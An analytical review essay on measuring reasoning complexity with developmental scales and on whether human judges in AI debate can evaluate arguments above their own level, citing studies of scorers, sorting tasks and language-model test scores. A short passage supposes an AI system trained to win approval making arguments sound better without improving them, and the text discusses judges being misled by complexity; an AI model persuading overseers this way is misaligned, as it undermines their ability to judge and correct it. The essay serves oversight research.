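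Agreement rates depend heavily on how close two scores must be to count as agreeing. In Dawson's think-aloud study, published in the Genetic Epistemologist, the six scorers trained on hierarchical complexity agreed within one order 98% of the time. But if two scorers each randomly assigned 20% of a set of passages to order 10, 60% to order 11 and 20% to order 12, they would agree within one order 92% of the time. Within half an order, the six scorers agreed with each other 79% of the time on average. They agreed with the two scorers trained on older systems 71% of the time on average, and one of those pairs agreed only 42% of the time.

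Agreement within a fifth of a level is much harder to reach by luck. If 85% of the differences between analysts' scores are smaller than 0.2 and scoring errors follow a normal curve, each analyst's error has a standard deviation of about 0.1 of a level. Lectica's training results provide a rough check on this estimate. In one programme, 185 managers took a decision-making test twice, nine months apart, and gained an average of 0.17 of a level, with a t statistic of 14.39. Since t is the average change divided by its standard error, the individual changes had a standard deviation of about 0.16. That spread includes the errors in both scores, so if the errors were independent, each had a standard deviation of at most 0.11.

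The same calculation for a group of 44 people in 2010 gives a spread of 0.48, so the error could be three times as large. Either those people changed by very different amounts or their scores were much less exact. Some errors would not show up in this check. For instance, a writer who likes abstract words may score too high both times.

Lectica also reports that average scores do not rise on a retest when people receive no feedback. This is evidence against a practice effect, but individual scores could still rise and fall while the average stayed the same.

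How much an error matters depends on how different the people are. Reliability in this sense is the share of the variation in scores that is not error:

reliability = 1 − (error variance / total variance)

Suppose the scores of a group of adult judges have a standard deviation of 0.3 of a level. If the measurement error is 0.1 of a level, reliability is 0.89. If the error is 0.2, reliability falls to 0.56, and nearly half of the variance in the judges' scores is noise. The same instrument would have very high reliability in a sample that included both children and professors, because their scores would vary much more.

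### Integrative complexity and the dispute over AutoIC

Scorers of integrative complexity reach good agreement in independent laboratories. Suedfeld, Tetlock and Streufert (1992), in *Conceptual/integrative complexity*, count coders as qualified when they reach 85% agreement, or a correlation of 0.85, with an expert. This usually takes a workshop of up to two weeks. UBC's *Welcome to the Complexity Materials Download Page* also sets a minimum of 0.85, and provides practice passages and a standard test for learners to download.

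In *Enhancing Theory-Informed Dictionary Approaches with “Glass-box” Machine Learning*, Dobbrick, Jakob and colleagues at the University of Mannheim met a comparable standard of reliability on rougher material. Three coders rated 100 online comments about religion in public life, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.85. Krippendorff's alpha is related to weighted kappa, not to Cronbach's alpha.

Automated scoring does less well than human scoring. Conway, Conway and colleagues (2014), in *Automated Integrative Complexity*, report that AutoIC reached an alpha of 0.72 on the standard coding test. Across nine datasets with over 1,300 paragraphs, its average correlation with human scores was 0.46, so it accounted for about a fifth of the variation in those scores. They call the overlap "only modest" and recommend that human scoring continue. For whole documents the correlation was about 0.82, because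 errors in single paragraphs partly cancel. The paragraph figure is more relevant to a debater's 100-word turn, which is much closer in length to a paragraph than to a document.

*Political Psychology* published responses the same year. In *Integrative Complexity Coding Raises Integratively Complex Issues* (2014), Tetlock, Metz and colleagues, two of whom had helped develop the human scoring, asked how to decide which is wrong when a coder and an algorithm disagree. If a program is judged by its correlation with human scores, every disagreement counts as the program's mistake, even if the coder was tired or disliked what the passage said. They also doubted that integrative complexity was defined precisely enough to automate its scoring. A writer can differentiate *dialectically*, by granting that opposing views have merit, or *elaboratively*, by developing many aspects of one view. An AI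 debater assigned to one side has good reason to do only the second. Another response, *Increased Complexity Has Its Benefits* (2014), drew on fifteen years of experience in automating similar coding schemes, including one for conceptual complexity.

*The Language of Dialogue Is Complex* (Robertson, Aiello and Quercia, 2019) reports the first test by outsiders, who ran AutoIC and a program of their own on the official test of 30 passages. AutoIC put 13 passages in the right band and the newer program put 16. The researchers had rounded AutoIC's fractional scores down to whole bands because the official handbook has no fractions, and this may have made some correct answers wrong. But AutoIC's errors were usually smaller, with a mean squared error of 1.33 against 1.80 for the newer program. So which program did better depends on whether the seven bands are treated as categories or as amounts.

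AutoIC's developers responded with an easier test, in which a program had to score samples of classic philosophy above Donald Trump's answers in the 2016 presidential debates. AutoIC did so in all 153 comparisons, and the newer program did so in 51. But the difference in complexity between classic philosophy and a televised debate is obvious, and oversight would require much finer distinctions.

### What Rasch analysis found

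Rasch modelling, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, places people and tasks on a single line. In its simplest form, a person's chance P of succeeding at a task depends only on the difference between the person's ability θ and the task's difficulty b:

ln(P / (1 − P)) = θ − b

The unit is the *logit*, the logarithm of the odds. A person whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time, and a person one logit higher succeeds 73% of the time. Interview answers are not simply right or wrong, so Dawson used a version that applies the formula to each step between neighbouring levels. For example, it gives the odds that an answer scores 11 if it scores either 10 or 11. The analysis estimates all the positions together, then compares the real scores with the model's predictions. People who often failed easy steps and passed hard ones would fit badly. A good fit supports the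 idea that one underlying quantity explains the scores.

Dawson (1998), in *Meaning and the Hierarchical Complexity of Language (Education as play)*, used this method on interviews in which 153 people explained what a good education is. She divided each interview into 2 to 15 complete arguments, and one scorer rated them all blind. Across the orders from abstract to metasystematic, each person's arguments were either all at one order or a mixture of two adjacent orders. People's positions on the logit scale formed clusters with wide gaps between them.

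In a larger study in 2005, Dawson, Commons, Fischer and Mark Wilson analysed the moral reasoning of 747 people aged 5 to 86. They found six levels in the expected sequence, with spurts and plateaus between them, according to the abstract in Lectica's annotated list of publications, *Articles & media*. People seem to move through a transition fairly quickly and then stay at a level for some time. If so, a score of 11.3 may often describe someone who reasons at level 11 in most passages and at level 12 in a few. Whether that person can follow a level 12 argument might depend on the passage.

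These results are better evidence for the order of the levels than for the distances between them. Subtracting one level from another requires equal steps between levels, and gaps on a logit line can be wide without being equal. The gaps also depend on the scorer. Someone trained to recognise six categories may sort borderline arguments into them too neatly, which would make people look more consistent than they are and push the clusters apart. Only one person scored the 1998 data, so this remains possible.

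Lectica reports that a single dimension explains 79% to 99% of the variance in its assessments and calls that dimension hierarchical complexity. A Rasch analysis cannot establish what the dimension is, because scores would also line up along one dimension if analysts were responding to verbal fluency or years of schooling.

### Three systems on the same interviews

One way to identify the dimension the scores measure is to score the same texts by different rules. In 2004 Dawson compared three scoring systems on 152 interviews with engineering students. One was William Perry's scheme, which describes how college students' ideas about knowledge change, from trusting that authorities have the right answer to making reasoned commitments under uncertainty. The others were the Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System and LAAS, the early computer program that counted vocabulary.

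The Perry scores and the hierarchical complexity scores agreed about as closely as two scorers using the same system usually do. LAAS agreed with the Perry scores about as well as with the hierarchical complexity scores, which is more surprising because Dawson and Wilson had built it to reproduce only the latter. Engineering students are also a fairly uniform group, which makes agreement harder to achieve than in a sample of both children and adults.

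Comparisons with Kohlberg's system point the same way. On 378 moral interviews with people aged 5 to 86, Dawson and colleagues found a correlation of 0.92 between the two sets of scores after correcting for measurement error. The correction is

corrected r = observed r / √(reliability₁ × reliability₂)

so an observed correlation of 0.83 between two measures with reliabilities of 0.90 becomes 0.92. It estimates how closely the measures would correlate if neither contained any error, and a researcher with actual scores has to work with the lower figure.

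Correlation is also unaffected by a constant difference between two scoring systems. In the think-aloud study, the scorers trained on hierarchical complexity gave scores about half an order higher than the others. This hardly affects a ranking of people, but if an argument were scored with one system and its judge with the other, the gap between them would shift by about half an order.

All of these systems descend from Jean Piaget's theory of cognitive development, and Dawson helped develop two of the three used in the engineering study. The systems' agreement is good evidence that scorers in this tradition recognise the same thing, but it doesn't show whether that thing affects what people can do elsewhere.

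### Does a score predict anything outside the test?

Lectica's main evidence on this point comes from a 40-hour leadership course, spread over nine months, for four levels of management in a large North American city. Colleagues rated the supervisors in a 360 review, and Lectica compared the ratings with changes in test scores.

| Relationship | People | Correlation | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervisor's growth and ratings from direct reports | 9 | 0.59 | 0.09 |
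| Supervisor's ratings and growth of direct reports | 10 | 0.60 | 0.07 |
| Growth of direct reports and supervisor's ratings from peers | 10 | 0.46 | 0.18 |

The p value is the probability of seeing a correlation at least this strong if no true correlation existed, and researchers conventionally look for less than 0.05. None of the three meets that standard. With ten people, a correlation of 0.60 is compatible with anything from about −0.05 to 0.89. Lectica calls the analysis preliminary, yet on the same page it states without qualification that its assessments "predict change in behavior". The one significant correlation, 0.19, is between the number of tests a supervisor took and the supervisor's own gain in test score, so it doesn't concern behaviour.

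Senior managers score higher. Before the course, the average was 11.5 for 7 upper-level managers, 11.4 for 43 mid-level managers and 11.2 for 57 supervisors. One would expect this if complex reasoning helps people in complex jobs, but senior managers may also have had more schooling and more practice at writing about decisions.

Scores also usually rise after training. But Lectica's table includes no untrained groups for comparison, and a course on decision-making teaches people the words that decision-makers use, which may itself raise their scores. The table also wrongly lists growth of 0.13 for a group of 43 people whose average fell from 11.32 to 11.19.

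A study of reading is closer to what a judge does. In 2016, Maria LaRusso, Dawson and colleagues found that academic language, perspective-taking and complex reasoning all predicted performance on a test of deep reading comprehension. They measured complex reasoning with one of Lectica's tests. Understanding a difficult text is part of judging an argument, but a reader can understand an argument and still accept a false conclusion.

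Other researchers have used Lectica's scores more often than they have tested them. The doctoral theses on the publication list, from Harvard, Fielding Graduate University, Columbia's Teachers College and the University of Western Australia, mostly apply the scale to a new subject. Two of the Harvard authors, Stein and Heikkinen, had also published with Dawson. Potter's thesis at Fielding compared the scores with an independent criterion, people's own reports of personal transformation. It followed ten people in a coaching programme and found that those who reported more transformation tended to show less development on the Lectical scale. The sample is too small to prove much, and people may be poor judges of their own transformation.

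No outside team seems to have rescored a substantial set of Lectical assessments and published the comparison, or tested whether the scores predict performance on a task that Lectica did not design. That is little independent testing for a measure that has been in commercial use for about two decades. Integrative complexity has had more scrutiny, including from researchers in Mannheim and Edinburgh.

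### Topic, schooling, vocabulary and length

People reason with more complexity about some topics than others. Suedfeld and colleagues report that when researchers retested people for conceptual complexity, the forerunner of integrative complexity, scores correlated in the 0.80s and 0.90s on topics in the same domain, but between the 0.40s and the 0.70s across different domains. A researcher writing in In-Mind, a psychology magazine, concludes that there is probably no fixed group of complex or simple thinkers. Fatigue and time pressure probably lower scores, and people generally score higher in writing than in speech.

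Developmental researchers have contrary evidence. Dawson compared scores from interviews about moral dilemmas, good education and the good life, using a different scoring system for each topic, and found corrected correlations of 0.90 to 0.97. However, all three topics concern what is good or right, whereas a judge in an AI debate might have to assess a claim about protein folding.

Scoring judges on the subject of the debate is the obvious remedy, but it would make their scores depend again on how much they know about that subject. A historian who knows no biology will write simply about proteins, however complex her reasoning about the causes of wars, so a low score would reflect missing facts as much as missing organisation.

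Schooling is harder to separate from level. In the study of 747 people, both age and education predicted level well during childhood, but education was the better predictor from late adolescence onwards. Developmental psychologists can fairly reply that this is not a defect in the theory, since education ought to make reasoning more complex. But a researcher who wants to predict judges' mistakes still has to show that the score adds predictive information beyond their highest degree, which is very easy to ask about.

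The evidence on length and long words is more reassuring. Human scores for integrative complexity rise with the number of words, the length of sentences and the share of long words, but Suedfeld and colleagues attribute only a small part of the variation to these features. Dobbrick and colleagues found a very weak correlation between human scores and the Flesch-Kincaid formula, which estimates reading difficulty from the lengths of words and sentences. Conway and colleagues report that AutoIC still predicted human scores after they controlled for superficial markers of complexity. Robertson and colleagues acknowledge that some link with length is unavoidable.

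Vocabulary raises a different problem for Lectica's programs, because they measure it. Dawson and Wilson reported in 2004 that LAAS agreed with human scorers within a third of an order more than 80% of the time. Kendall's tau, which is the share of text pairs that the two methods rank alike minus the share they rank in opposite ways, was 0.93. If there were no ties, they ranked about 96 or 97 of every hundred pairs alike. But the texts came from people aged from about four to adulthood, so most of those pairs would have been easy to rank.

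Dawson's 1998 study suggests that content and structure are related, but that a scorer could not substitute one for the other. Besides scoring hierarchical complexity, she coded 2,424 statements from the interviews by what they asserted. She then studied a group of statements that treated learning as a kind of play, from "learning is fun" to, at the highest order, the idea that learning requires a dialogue. Hierarchical complexity explained 25% of the differences in how difficult these statements were, or 46% after correction for error. The 46% may be too high, because Dawson credited people with simpler statements when she judged that their more complex ones required them.

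Counting words can still be a useful way to measure complexity. Dobbrick and colleagues tested word lists on 4,800 comments scored by hand and found that giving every category of words the same weight did more harm than ignoring word order. A program that learned the weights from human scores performed about as well as one that learned from the full text. CLAS also does more than add up words, but outsiders can't check how well it works because its dictionary is proprietary.

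In its defence, Lectica says its analysts keep adding new meanings, and new ways of expressing old ones, from the responses people write, and that this helps to prevent bias against people who express the same idea in different words. The scorers also work without knowing a writer's ethnicity or other background. But frequent updates mean that a score from 2026 may come from a different version of the dictionary than a score from 2016, and a researcher comparing them would need to know which version produced each. The rules for scoring hierarchical complexity by hand are public, so an independent team could at least test CLAS without seeing the dictionary, by scoring a sample of texts and comparing the results with the program's.

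### The ceiling

Almost all of this evidence concerns levels that a fair number of people reach. The 747 people in the moral reasoning study, aged up to 86, showed six levels. The highest of these, on the scale that Dawson's scorers used, is order 12, the metasystematic order. Higher orders are defined, but there is almost no data on them.

Kohlberg may have defined his lower stages wrongly because, according to Dawson, the people in his sample were too old to show them. In 637 interviews scored with both Kohlberg's system and the Hierarchical Complexity Scoring System, the two agreed within half an order 84% to 89% of the time from the formal order upwards, but only 50% to 61% of the time at the concrete and abstract orders. People at Kohlberg's lowest two stages also had more scattered scores. The definitions of the highest orders could be wrong in the same way, because there are so few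 people at those orders to interview.

The evidence on integrative complexity has a similar gap. Only five of the 30 passages in the official test are above band 4, and neither AutoIC nor any of the models that Robertson and colleagues trained placed any of them in the correct band. In the larger collection they used for training, AutoIC recognised one of the 20 band 5 passages.

The scorer who rated the "richer" life passage formal did so because she found no evidence of a higher level. Choosing the lowest level that explains the text is sensible for a short answer from an ordinary interview, but it lowers the score when the scorer misses some of the text's organisation. Nobody seems to have measured the scorers' own levels and tested whether they underrate reasoning above their own level.

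Commons and colleagues have a partial answer. They define each order only in terms of the one below it, so one can specify an order above 12 without finding a person who reasons at that order. A scorer might also be able to verify a connection that someone else has pointed out without being able to make it. But the definition does not help a scorer find the connection, and a program like CLAS can learn the vocabulary of level 13 only from texts that somebody has already placed at that level.

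If C is the highest level that a scorer can recognise, the scorer will measure the gap as

measured gap = min(level of the argument, C) − level of the judge

If a judge is at 11 and the scorer can recognise nothing above 12, arguments at 12, 13 and 14 all produce a measured gap of 1.

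## Can people judge arguments more complex than their own?

Even with a manual and time to study a text, a trained scorer may be unable to recognise anything above order 12. Someone judging an AI system's argument has no manual, and if the argument is above their own level, they may have little to go on except how good it sounds. Psychologists began studying such impressions in the late 1960s to test Kohlberg's claim that each stage of moral reasoning reorganises the one before it. If he was right, people should see the weaknesses of arguments from stages they have left behind and have trouble with arguments from stages they have not reached.

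### Preference runs ahead of understanding

In 1969 James Rest, Elliot Turiel and Kohlberg gave children statements about moral dilemmas, with each statement typical of one stage. The children, some about 10 to 12 years old and others 13 or 14, rated the statements and restated them in their own words. Restating is a fairly strict test of understanding. Suppose a statement says that Heinz should not steal the drug because society would fall apart if everyone with a good motive stole. A child who restates this as "everyone would think Heinz was a bad person" has kept the conclusion but replaced a stage 4 argument about social order with a stage 3 argument about approval.

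The children rated statements from one stage below their own as worse than their own reasoning, and statements from one stage above as better. But they often preferred the higher statement without understanding it. When they preferred a statement from one stage above, they seemed to grasp its implications 43% of the time, compared with 28% for statements from two stages above.

Rest followed this with his own study in 1973. According to Crain's summary of the two studies in *Kohlberg's Stages of Moral Development* (1985), adolescents understood lower-stage reasoning but disliked it, and preferred the highest stage they heard, whether or not they fully understood it. Crain suggests that they had some intuitive sense that the higher stages were more adequate. They may also have liked the wording, since higher-stage statements tend to mention rights, justice and the good of society.

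Long words and complicated sentences could have had the same effect. In 1984, Lawrence Walker, Brian de Vries and Shelley Bichard objected that earlier experiments had used only some of the stages and had not ruled out difficult language as an explanation. They used five stages, assigned each participant to a stage using Kohlberg's interview, and asked participants to choose between pairs of statements. *Hierarchical Structure of Moral Stages Assessed by a Sorting Task* (Boom, Brugman and van der Heijden, 2001) reports that people still valued the higher-stage statements more after Walker's team had controlled for language difficulty. Walker and his colleagues summarised the earlier experiments as showing that people could accurately paraphrase statements up to one stage above their own, but no higher.

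Boom and colleagues find this last result puzzling, because a person who gives a proper stage 4 paraphrase has just produced some stage 4 reasoning, yet scored at stage 3 in the interview. Part of the explanation may be that people have to build an argument from nothing in the interview, while a paraphrase starts from someone else's. Rest, Narvaez and colleagues (1999), in *A Neo-Kohlbergian Approach*, compare this to an old telephone number, which is hard to recall but easy to pick out from a list of five. They add that reasoning from Kohlberg's highest stages, which interviewers almost never hear, turns up more often when people only have to recognise it.

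This means judges may not start having trouble right at a complexity gap of zero. A judge whose own essay scores 10 may be able to follow some arguments that score 11, although 43% is far from reliable understanding.

### Sorting nine statements

Boom and colleagues ran the most thorough study of the question, with 553 Dutch university students and 196 Russian school students. Each participant read a dilemma and put nine short justifications in order, from simplistic and least sensible to wise and most sensible. They did this with three sets of justifications, one for Heinz not stealing, one for him stealing, and one about keeping a promise. The justifications came from Kohlberg's scoring manual and covered stages 1 to 5 and the four steps between them (1/2, 2/3 and so on).

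The design removes several simpler explanations. Every statement in a set recommended the same action, so participants could not rank one higher because they preferred its conclusion. The researchers also told participants to ignore whether they agreed. They kept the statements in each set similar in length and scored the complexity of each sentence, which did not correlate significantly with stage.

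To compare a participant's order with Kohlberg's, Boom and colleagues calculated the correlation between the two. For two rankings of n items without ties, this is

r = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between the two ranks of each statement. With nine statements, r = 1 − Σd²/120. It is 1 if the participant reproduces Kohlberg's order exactly, and averages 0 for people who shuffle the statements blindly.

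| Group | People | Average correlation with Kohlberg's order |
|---|---|---|
| Russian students, average age 14 | 103 | 0.34 |
| Russian students, average age 16 | 93 | 0.42 |
| Dutch university students, 1999 | 278 | 0.53 |
| Dutch university students, 1998 | 275 | 0.59 |
| *Regrouped by stage:* stage 2/3 | 45 | 0.33 |
| Stage 3 | 234 | 0.48 |
| Stage 3/4 | 163 | 0.62 |

The last three rows regroup the Russian students and the 1998 Dutch students by their scores on a multiple-choice questionnaire about moral reasoning, which the 1999 students did not take. Students with higher scores came closer to sorting the statements as Kohlberg would have, and the differences between the score groups are statistically significant.

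These averages don't show where in the order people went wrong. To find that out, the researchers used correspondence analysis, which adjusts the distances between the nine statements until the average correlation is as high as possible. It places two statements far apart if nearly everyone can distinguish them, and close together if people order them more or less at random. In an invented example from the paper, 50 people rank four stages, and 47 of them put stage 1 at the bottom but people often confuse the other three. Stage 1 gets a value of −1.66, and stages 2, 3 and 4 get 0.44, 0.56 and 0.66.

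For the Dutch students, the values rose steadily up to stage 4 and then levelled off, while for the Russian students they levelled off at about stage 3. Among the groups formed from the questionnaire, the values kept rising for longer in groups with higher scores, roughly up to each group's own stage. People agreed on which of two statements was wiser up to that stage, but mostly didn't beyond it. On average they still placed the top statements above the lowest ones, but they could not say which of the top ones was highest.

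The pattern is clear for the groups, but the correlations are too low to conclude that individuals rank statements accurately below their own stage and poorly above it. Someone who puts the five statements from stage 1 to stage 3 in exactly the right places and shuffles the other four adds 10 to Σd² on average, which gives an expected correlation of 1 − 10/120, or 0.92. The better Dutch group averaged 0.59, less than the 0.71 expected from someone who gets only the three lowest statements right and shuffles the other six. The youngest Russians averaged 0.34, about what one would expect from people who could reliably identify only the lowest statement. Real errors were no doubt spread more evenly, but there were many at every stage. Boom and colleagues acknowledge this and point out that only 2 of the 749 participants gave the same ranking for all three sets.

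The comparison between groups has its own weaknesses. The Dutch and Russian students differed in age, schooling and language. The Dutch students also saw the statements in random order on a computer, while the Russians received paper cards in a fixed order, which may have affected the sorting. Regrouping the students by stage does not remove these differences, because the three stage groups had average ages of 15, 19 and 23, and the lowest group probably consisted largely of Russian teenagers. The correlations within each sample are better evidence. Questionnaire score and sorting had a correlation of 0.42 among the 1998 Dutch students and 0.33 among the youngest Russians. Nationality cannot explain those figures, though verbal intelligence might explain some of them.

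No one measured each participant's stage by interview, either. Boom and colleagues chose not to because the interview assumes the order of the stages, which they wanted to test. But their questionnaire contains nothing above stage 4, so it can't identify students who had gone further.

Researchers also dispute what the top of Kohlberg's scale measures. Nicholas Emler and his colleagues have argued that the difference between stages 4 and 5 is political, with conservatives favouring one and liberals the other. In that case, students who disagreed about the order of those statements might still have understood all of them. Boom and colleagues concede that they can't completely rule this out, but reply that politics would not easily explain the differences by age and questionnaire score.

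### When the order fails to appear

Other research used the Defining Issues Test, a questionnaire that Rest developed from his early experiments. It presents six dilemmas, each with 12 considerations, and people rate how important each consideration is. For the Heinz dilemma, the considerations include whether the community's laws will be upheld (stage 4) and whether it is natural for a loving husband to steal (stage 3). In 1978 Mark Davison and two colleagues analysed such ratings and found that they supported Kohlberg's order of the stages.

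Hofmann, Miller and Epstein (1984), in *Stage Structure in Objective Moral Judgment*, tried to repeat this and failed. They questioned the original sample, whose oldest group consisted of 25 seminarians and 15 doctoral students of moral philosophy, all with a professional interest in moral dilemmas. Their 234 participants were 78 school students aged 13 to 16, 78 older school students and undergraduates, and 78 adults, mostly graduate students in education.

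If people's ratings reflect an ordered series of stages, ratings of neighbouring stages should correlate most strongly and those of distant stages least. This was roughly true of the lower stages. But stage 5A, one of the two parts into which Kohlberg divided stage 5, correlated at 0.62 with stage 3 and at only 0.43 with its neighbour, 5B. Another analysis placed all the stages along a single line. Stages 2, 3, 4, 5A and 6 fell in the expected order, though 4 and 5A were almost at the same point, but 5B fell below stage 2. The oldest and youngest participants had almost the same average position on that line, 0.02 and 0.03, though the theory predicts that older people will be higher.

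Hofmann and colleagues blame the test rather than Kohlberg's theory. Their results may even be expected if people can't evaluate reasoning above their own stage. Boom and Molenaar (1989), in *A developmental model of hierarchical stage structure in objective moral judgements*, proposed a model in which a person's ratings follow the order of the stages up to their own stage and show no order above it. In a sample where few people have reached the highest stages, the expected pattern of correlations should then break down among those stages. Hofmann and colleagues found that only stages 5A, 5B and 6 broke the pattern.

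This explanation was proposed after the results were known, and poorly written items for the highest stages would cause the same breakdown, as would the political differences Emler describes. Boom and Molenaar tested their model on ratings from 180 students aged 14 to 24 and reported results in its favour. However, the 2001 paper, which shares an author with theirs, describes the effects as not strong and says that nobody else has replicated them. In 1973, Rest had 47 people rank six stages and got no clear result either, perhaps because the group was so small.

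The choice of question probably matters too, because a person can think a consideration unimportant to Heinz's decision and still recognise it as sophisticated. Boom and colleagues asked about sophistication directly, and their sample of 749 people was large enough to detect a pattern that is very faint in any one person. It is fair to conclude that the effect exists in groups sorting well-matched statements but is weak enough to disappear with a different instrument.

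### Longer texts and other subjects

The statements in the sorting task averaged between 54 and 74 characters. *The Relation of Moral Judgment Development and Educational Experience to Recall of Moral Narratives* (Narvaez and Gleason, 2007) used texts closer to ordinary reading. The participants were 37 undergraduates, 34 Lutheran seminarians and 16 graduate students in philosophy or political science. Everyone read an editorial about euthanasia, a news report about a man who confessed to murder after 20 years, two stories about moral decisions, and a neutral story about someone's tiring week. They then returned the texts and wrote down what they remembered.

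All three groups recalled about the same share of the neutral story, between 40% and 43%. On the two newspaper pieces, the undergraduates recalled 23% of the events, the seminarians 29% and the graduate students 39%. The groups differed most on stage 5 arguments. The graduate students' recall of these was 0.93 standard deviations above the overall average, and the undergraduates' was 0.45 below it. The undergraduates remembered the stage 1 arguments best. Poor memory or lack of effort would have lowered recall of the neutral story as well.

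The graduate students may have done better because they knew the subject. Someone who has taken a seminar on euthanasia will recognise the arguments in an editorial about it, whatever their own level of reasoning. Narvaez and Gleason partly address this by controlling for training, as well as for age and recall of the neutral story. Scores on the Defining Issues Test still predicted recall of stage 5 arguments, and accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation. That is a sizeable effect, but familiarity with moral ideas also raises scores on a test of moral reasoning, and there were only 16 graduate students.

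An earlier study by Narvaez (1998) found that readers forgot some arguments, recalled others that had never been in the text, and distorted the stories to fit their own level of moral judgment. Readers with higher moral judgment scores invented more high-level arguments than readers with lower scores. A judge might likewise misremember an AI system's argument as a simpler one, then approve or reject that version without noticing the difference.

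Research on reading has found a similar pattern outside moral reasoning, but there the explanation is background knowledge. Narvaez and Gleason cite experiments in which people who knew little about baseball could use only what a text about the game said explicitly, while experts filled in the rest. In other work, readers who lacked background knowledge understood a text poorly and added mistaken details when they recalled it. These errors are much like the ones a complexity gap is supposed to produce, but they come from a lack of knowledge rather than a lower developmental level. Studies in science, law or medicine that scored the levels of both text and reader, with knowledge held equal, would better separate the two explanations, but none seems to exist.

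### What this implies for a judge

A judge who prefers arguments without being able to evaluate them is dangerous in a consultancy, where the only argument may be wrong. In a debate the effect depends on which side argues at the higher level. Suppose that the argument for the true answer is the more complex one in a share p of debates, and that a judge who can't evaluate either argument picks the more complex one with probability q. The judge is then right with probability

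pq + (1 − p)(1 − q)

If complexity is unrelated to truth, p is 0.5 and the judge is right half the time, however strong the preference for complexity. If the judge picks the more complex argument 80% of the time (q = 0.8) and the false side is more complex in six debates out of ten (p = 0.4), the judge is right 44% of the time, which is worse than chance. When both arguments are above the judge's level, even the preference for complexity would give little guidance, because people in the sorting study mostly couldn't agree which of two such statements was wiser.

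However, none of these experiments measured whether people accept false conclusions. Participants in the sorting task judged how wise a justification was, and the Heinz dilemma has no right answer, as the two opposite sets of reasons show. They heard no rebuttals and could not ask questions. Nearly all were students, and about 80% of the Dutch ones were women. A Kohlberg stage also only approximates an order of hierarchical complexity.

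People who prefer an argument they don't understand may also be responding to its quality. Rest and colleagues mention an experiment in which people could tell which of two problems had a solution without knowing the solution, and they point out that experts often can't explain how they solve problems in their own field. If people can sense the quality of an argument before they can put it into words, testing them by paraphrase would underestimate how well they judge. Crain's adolescents might then have been right to trust the higher stage. But this intuition presumably comes from experience with arguments that sounded better and turned out to be better, and an AI system trained to win approval could learn to make arguments sound better without improving them.

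### Help and coaching

A judge doesn't have to work alone, and people reason at higher levels when they have help. Kurt Fischer, whose skill levels underlie the Lectical scale, described a person's level as a range, with a functional level for unaided work and a higher, optimal level that the person can reach when someone else has just supplied the key ideas. On that view, a judge has at least two levels, and the size of the complexity gap depends on which one a researcher subtracts from the argument's level.

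Research on moral reasoning includes many attempts to raise people's level of reasoning by teaching. Turiel exposed 44 seventh-grade boys to arguments from one stage below their own, one stage above or two stages above. Arguments from one stage above influenced the boys most, and those from two stages above influenced them least. But Crain describes the changes from listening to adults in this way as slight.

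Another of Kohlberg's students, Moshe Blatt, had children argue with one another instead. He led 12 weekly discussions with sixth graders and encouraged arguments one stage above those of most of the class. More than half of the children moved up a full stage. Later researchers, some of whom ran longer courses, usually saw gains of a third of a stage or less, which was still significantly more than in groups that had no discussions. Coaching like this would therefore be a slow way to prepare judges for arguments a whole level above their own.

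All these courses tested the reasoning people could produce on their own afterwards, but a judge only needs to follow an argument. No published study seems to have measured how much more complex an argument people can evaluate when they get hints, a diagram of the reasoning or a chance to ask questions.

One of Blatt's discussions shows both the promise of such help and a difficulty with it. In the story, a man takes a stranger's car by force to get his injured son to hospital, after the stranger has refused to lend it. One boy felt that the stranger had done something terrible and could be charged with murder if the son died. When a classmate replied that the stranger had broken no law, the boy had no answer but still felt that the refusal was wrong. Blatt then supplied the missing distinction by saying that the stranger's behaviour was morally wrong, because it was against God's laws, but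 not legally wrong.

Crain thinks the boy was ready to appreciate the distinction because he had been struggling to find one, but would have preferred Blatt to ask a question and let the boy work it out. Instead, Blatt gave him the idea he needed together with a verdict on the case. A judge who asks an AI system to explain its own argument is in a similar position. The explanation may help the judge follow the reasoning, but it comes from the system that is arguing for the conclusion.

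## What happens when these scales are used on text written by AI?

Language models' writing usually scores high on developmental scales, often above the average adult's. A high score could mean that the text relates its ideas in a complex way, or only that it contains the words people use when they do so. In the first case, the argument may be too complex for a judge to follow. In the second, the argument sounds complex but may have a simple structure, or almost none.

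The complexity gap depends on the level of the written argument, whether or not the model reasoned the way its text suggests. Most published studies are about the model instead, so their results need some reinterpretation before they can be applied to judges.

### Early tests with ready-made statements

The Defining Issues Test was an obvious place to start because respondents rank considerations already assigned to a stage, so nobody has to score any writing. In *Probing the Moral Development of Large Language Models through Defining Issues Test*, Tanmay, Agarwal and colleagues (2023) gave it to seven models, using five of the original dilemmas and four new ones that the models could not have seen in training. The main result, the P-score, depends on the four considerations that a respondent ranks highest. The first choice is worth 4 points, the second 3, the third 2 and the fourth 1, but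 a choice only earns its points if it comes from Kohlberg's stage 5 or 6. The P-score is ten times the total, so a respondent whose first and third choices come from those stages gets 10 × (4 + 2) = 60.

GPT-4 averaged 55.68, within the range of 53 to 63 that surveys report for graduate students. GPT-3 averaged 29.84, close to the 30.56 expected from random ranking, and often picked whichever considerations stood first, third, fifth and seventh in the list. Scores varied a good deal between dilemmas, and every model did poorly on two of them. *Potential Benefits of Employing Large Language Models in Research in Moral Education* (2023) reports a score of 45.83 for ChatGPT on a shortened version of the test, compared with a median of 50 for undergraduates. *Do Moral Judgment and Reasoning Capability of LLMs Change with Language?* (2024) extended the test to other languages.

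A model can score well on this test by preferring statements that mention rights and justice, as some of Rest's adolescents may have done. The model doesn't write an argument for the test, so its P-score can't be used as a measure of an argument's level.

### One questionnaire, three kinds of author

Xiao and colleagues wanted to find out whether language models can recognise Kegan's stages, so they needed answers with a known stage. They took 23 descriptions of people from the literature on adult development, including a teacher at stage 3 and an executive between stages 4 and 5. They had Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro complete the 20 unfinished sentences as each person might, six times per person. They told it to use mostly plain language and to avoid words that would give the stage away. This produced 138 sets of answers.

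Twelve models tried to identify the intended stages. Claude Opus 4.6, Grok 4.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro itself got all 138 sets right. Five others made mistakes only on transitional stages such as 3/4. Two human raters with basic training did much worse on a sample of 46 sets, matching the intended stage 65% of the time overall and 39% on transitional stages. Their label was never off by more than half a stage.

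The models probably associate similar language with each of Kegan's stages, rather than understanding the stages that much better than people do. Gemini would have used that language, and other models, trained on much the same books and web pages, would have recognised it. When Gemini later rated the answers line by line, it placed almost every line it had written for a stage 4 persona at stage 4. Real people's answers were much less uniform. The human raters placed 28% of the machine-written sets above the intended stage and 7% below it, even though the researchers used the lower label whenever the two raters differed.

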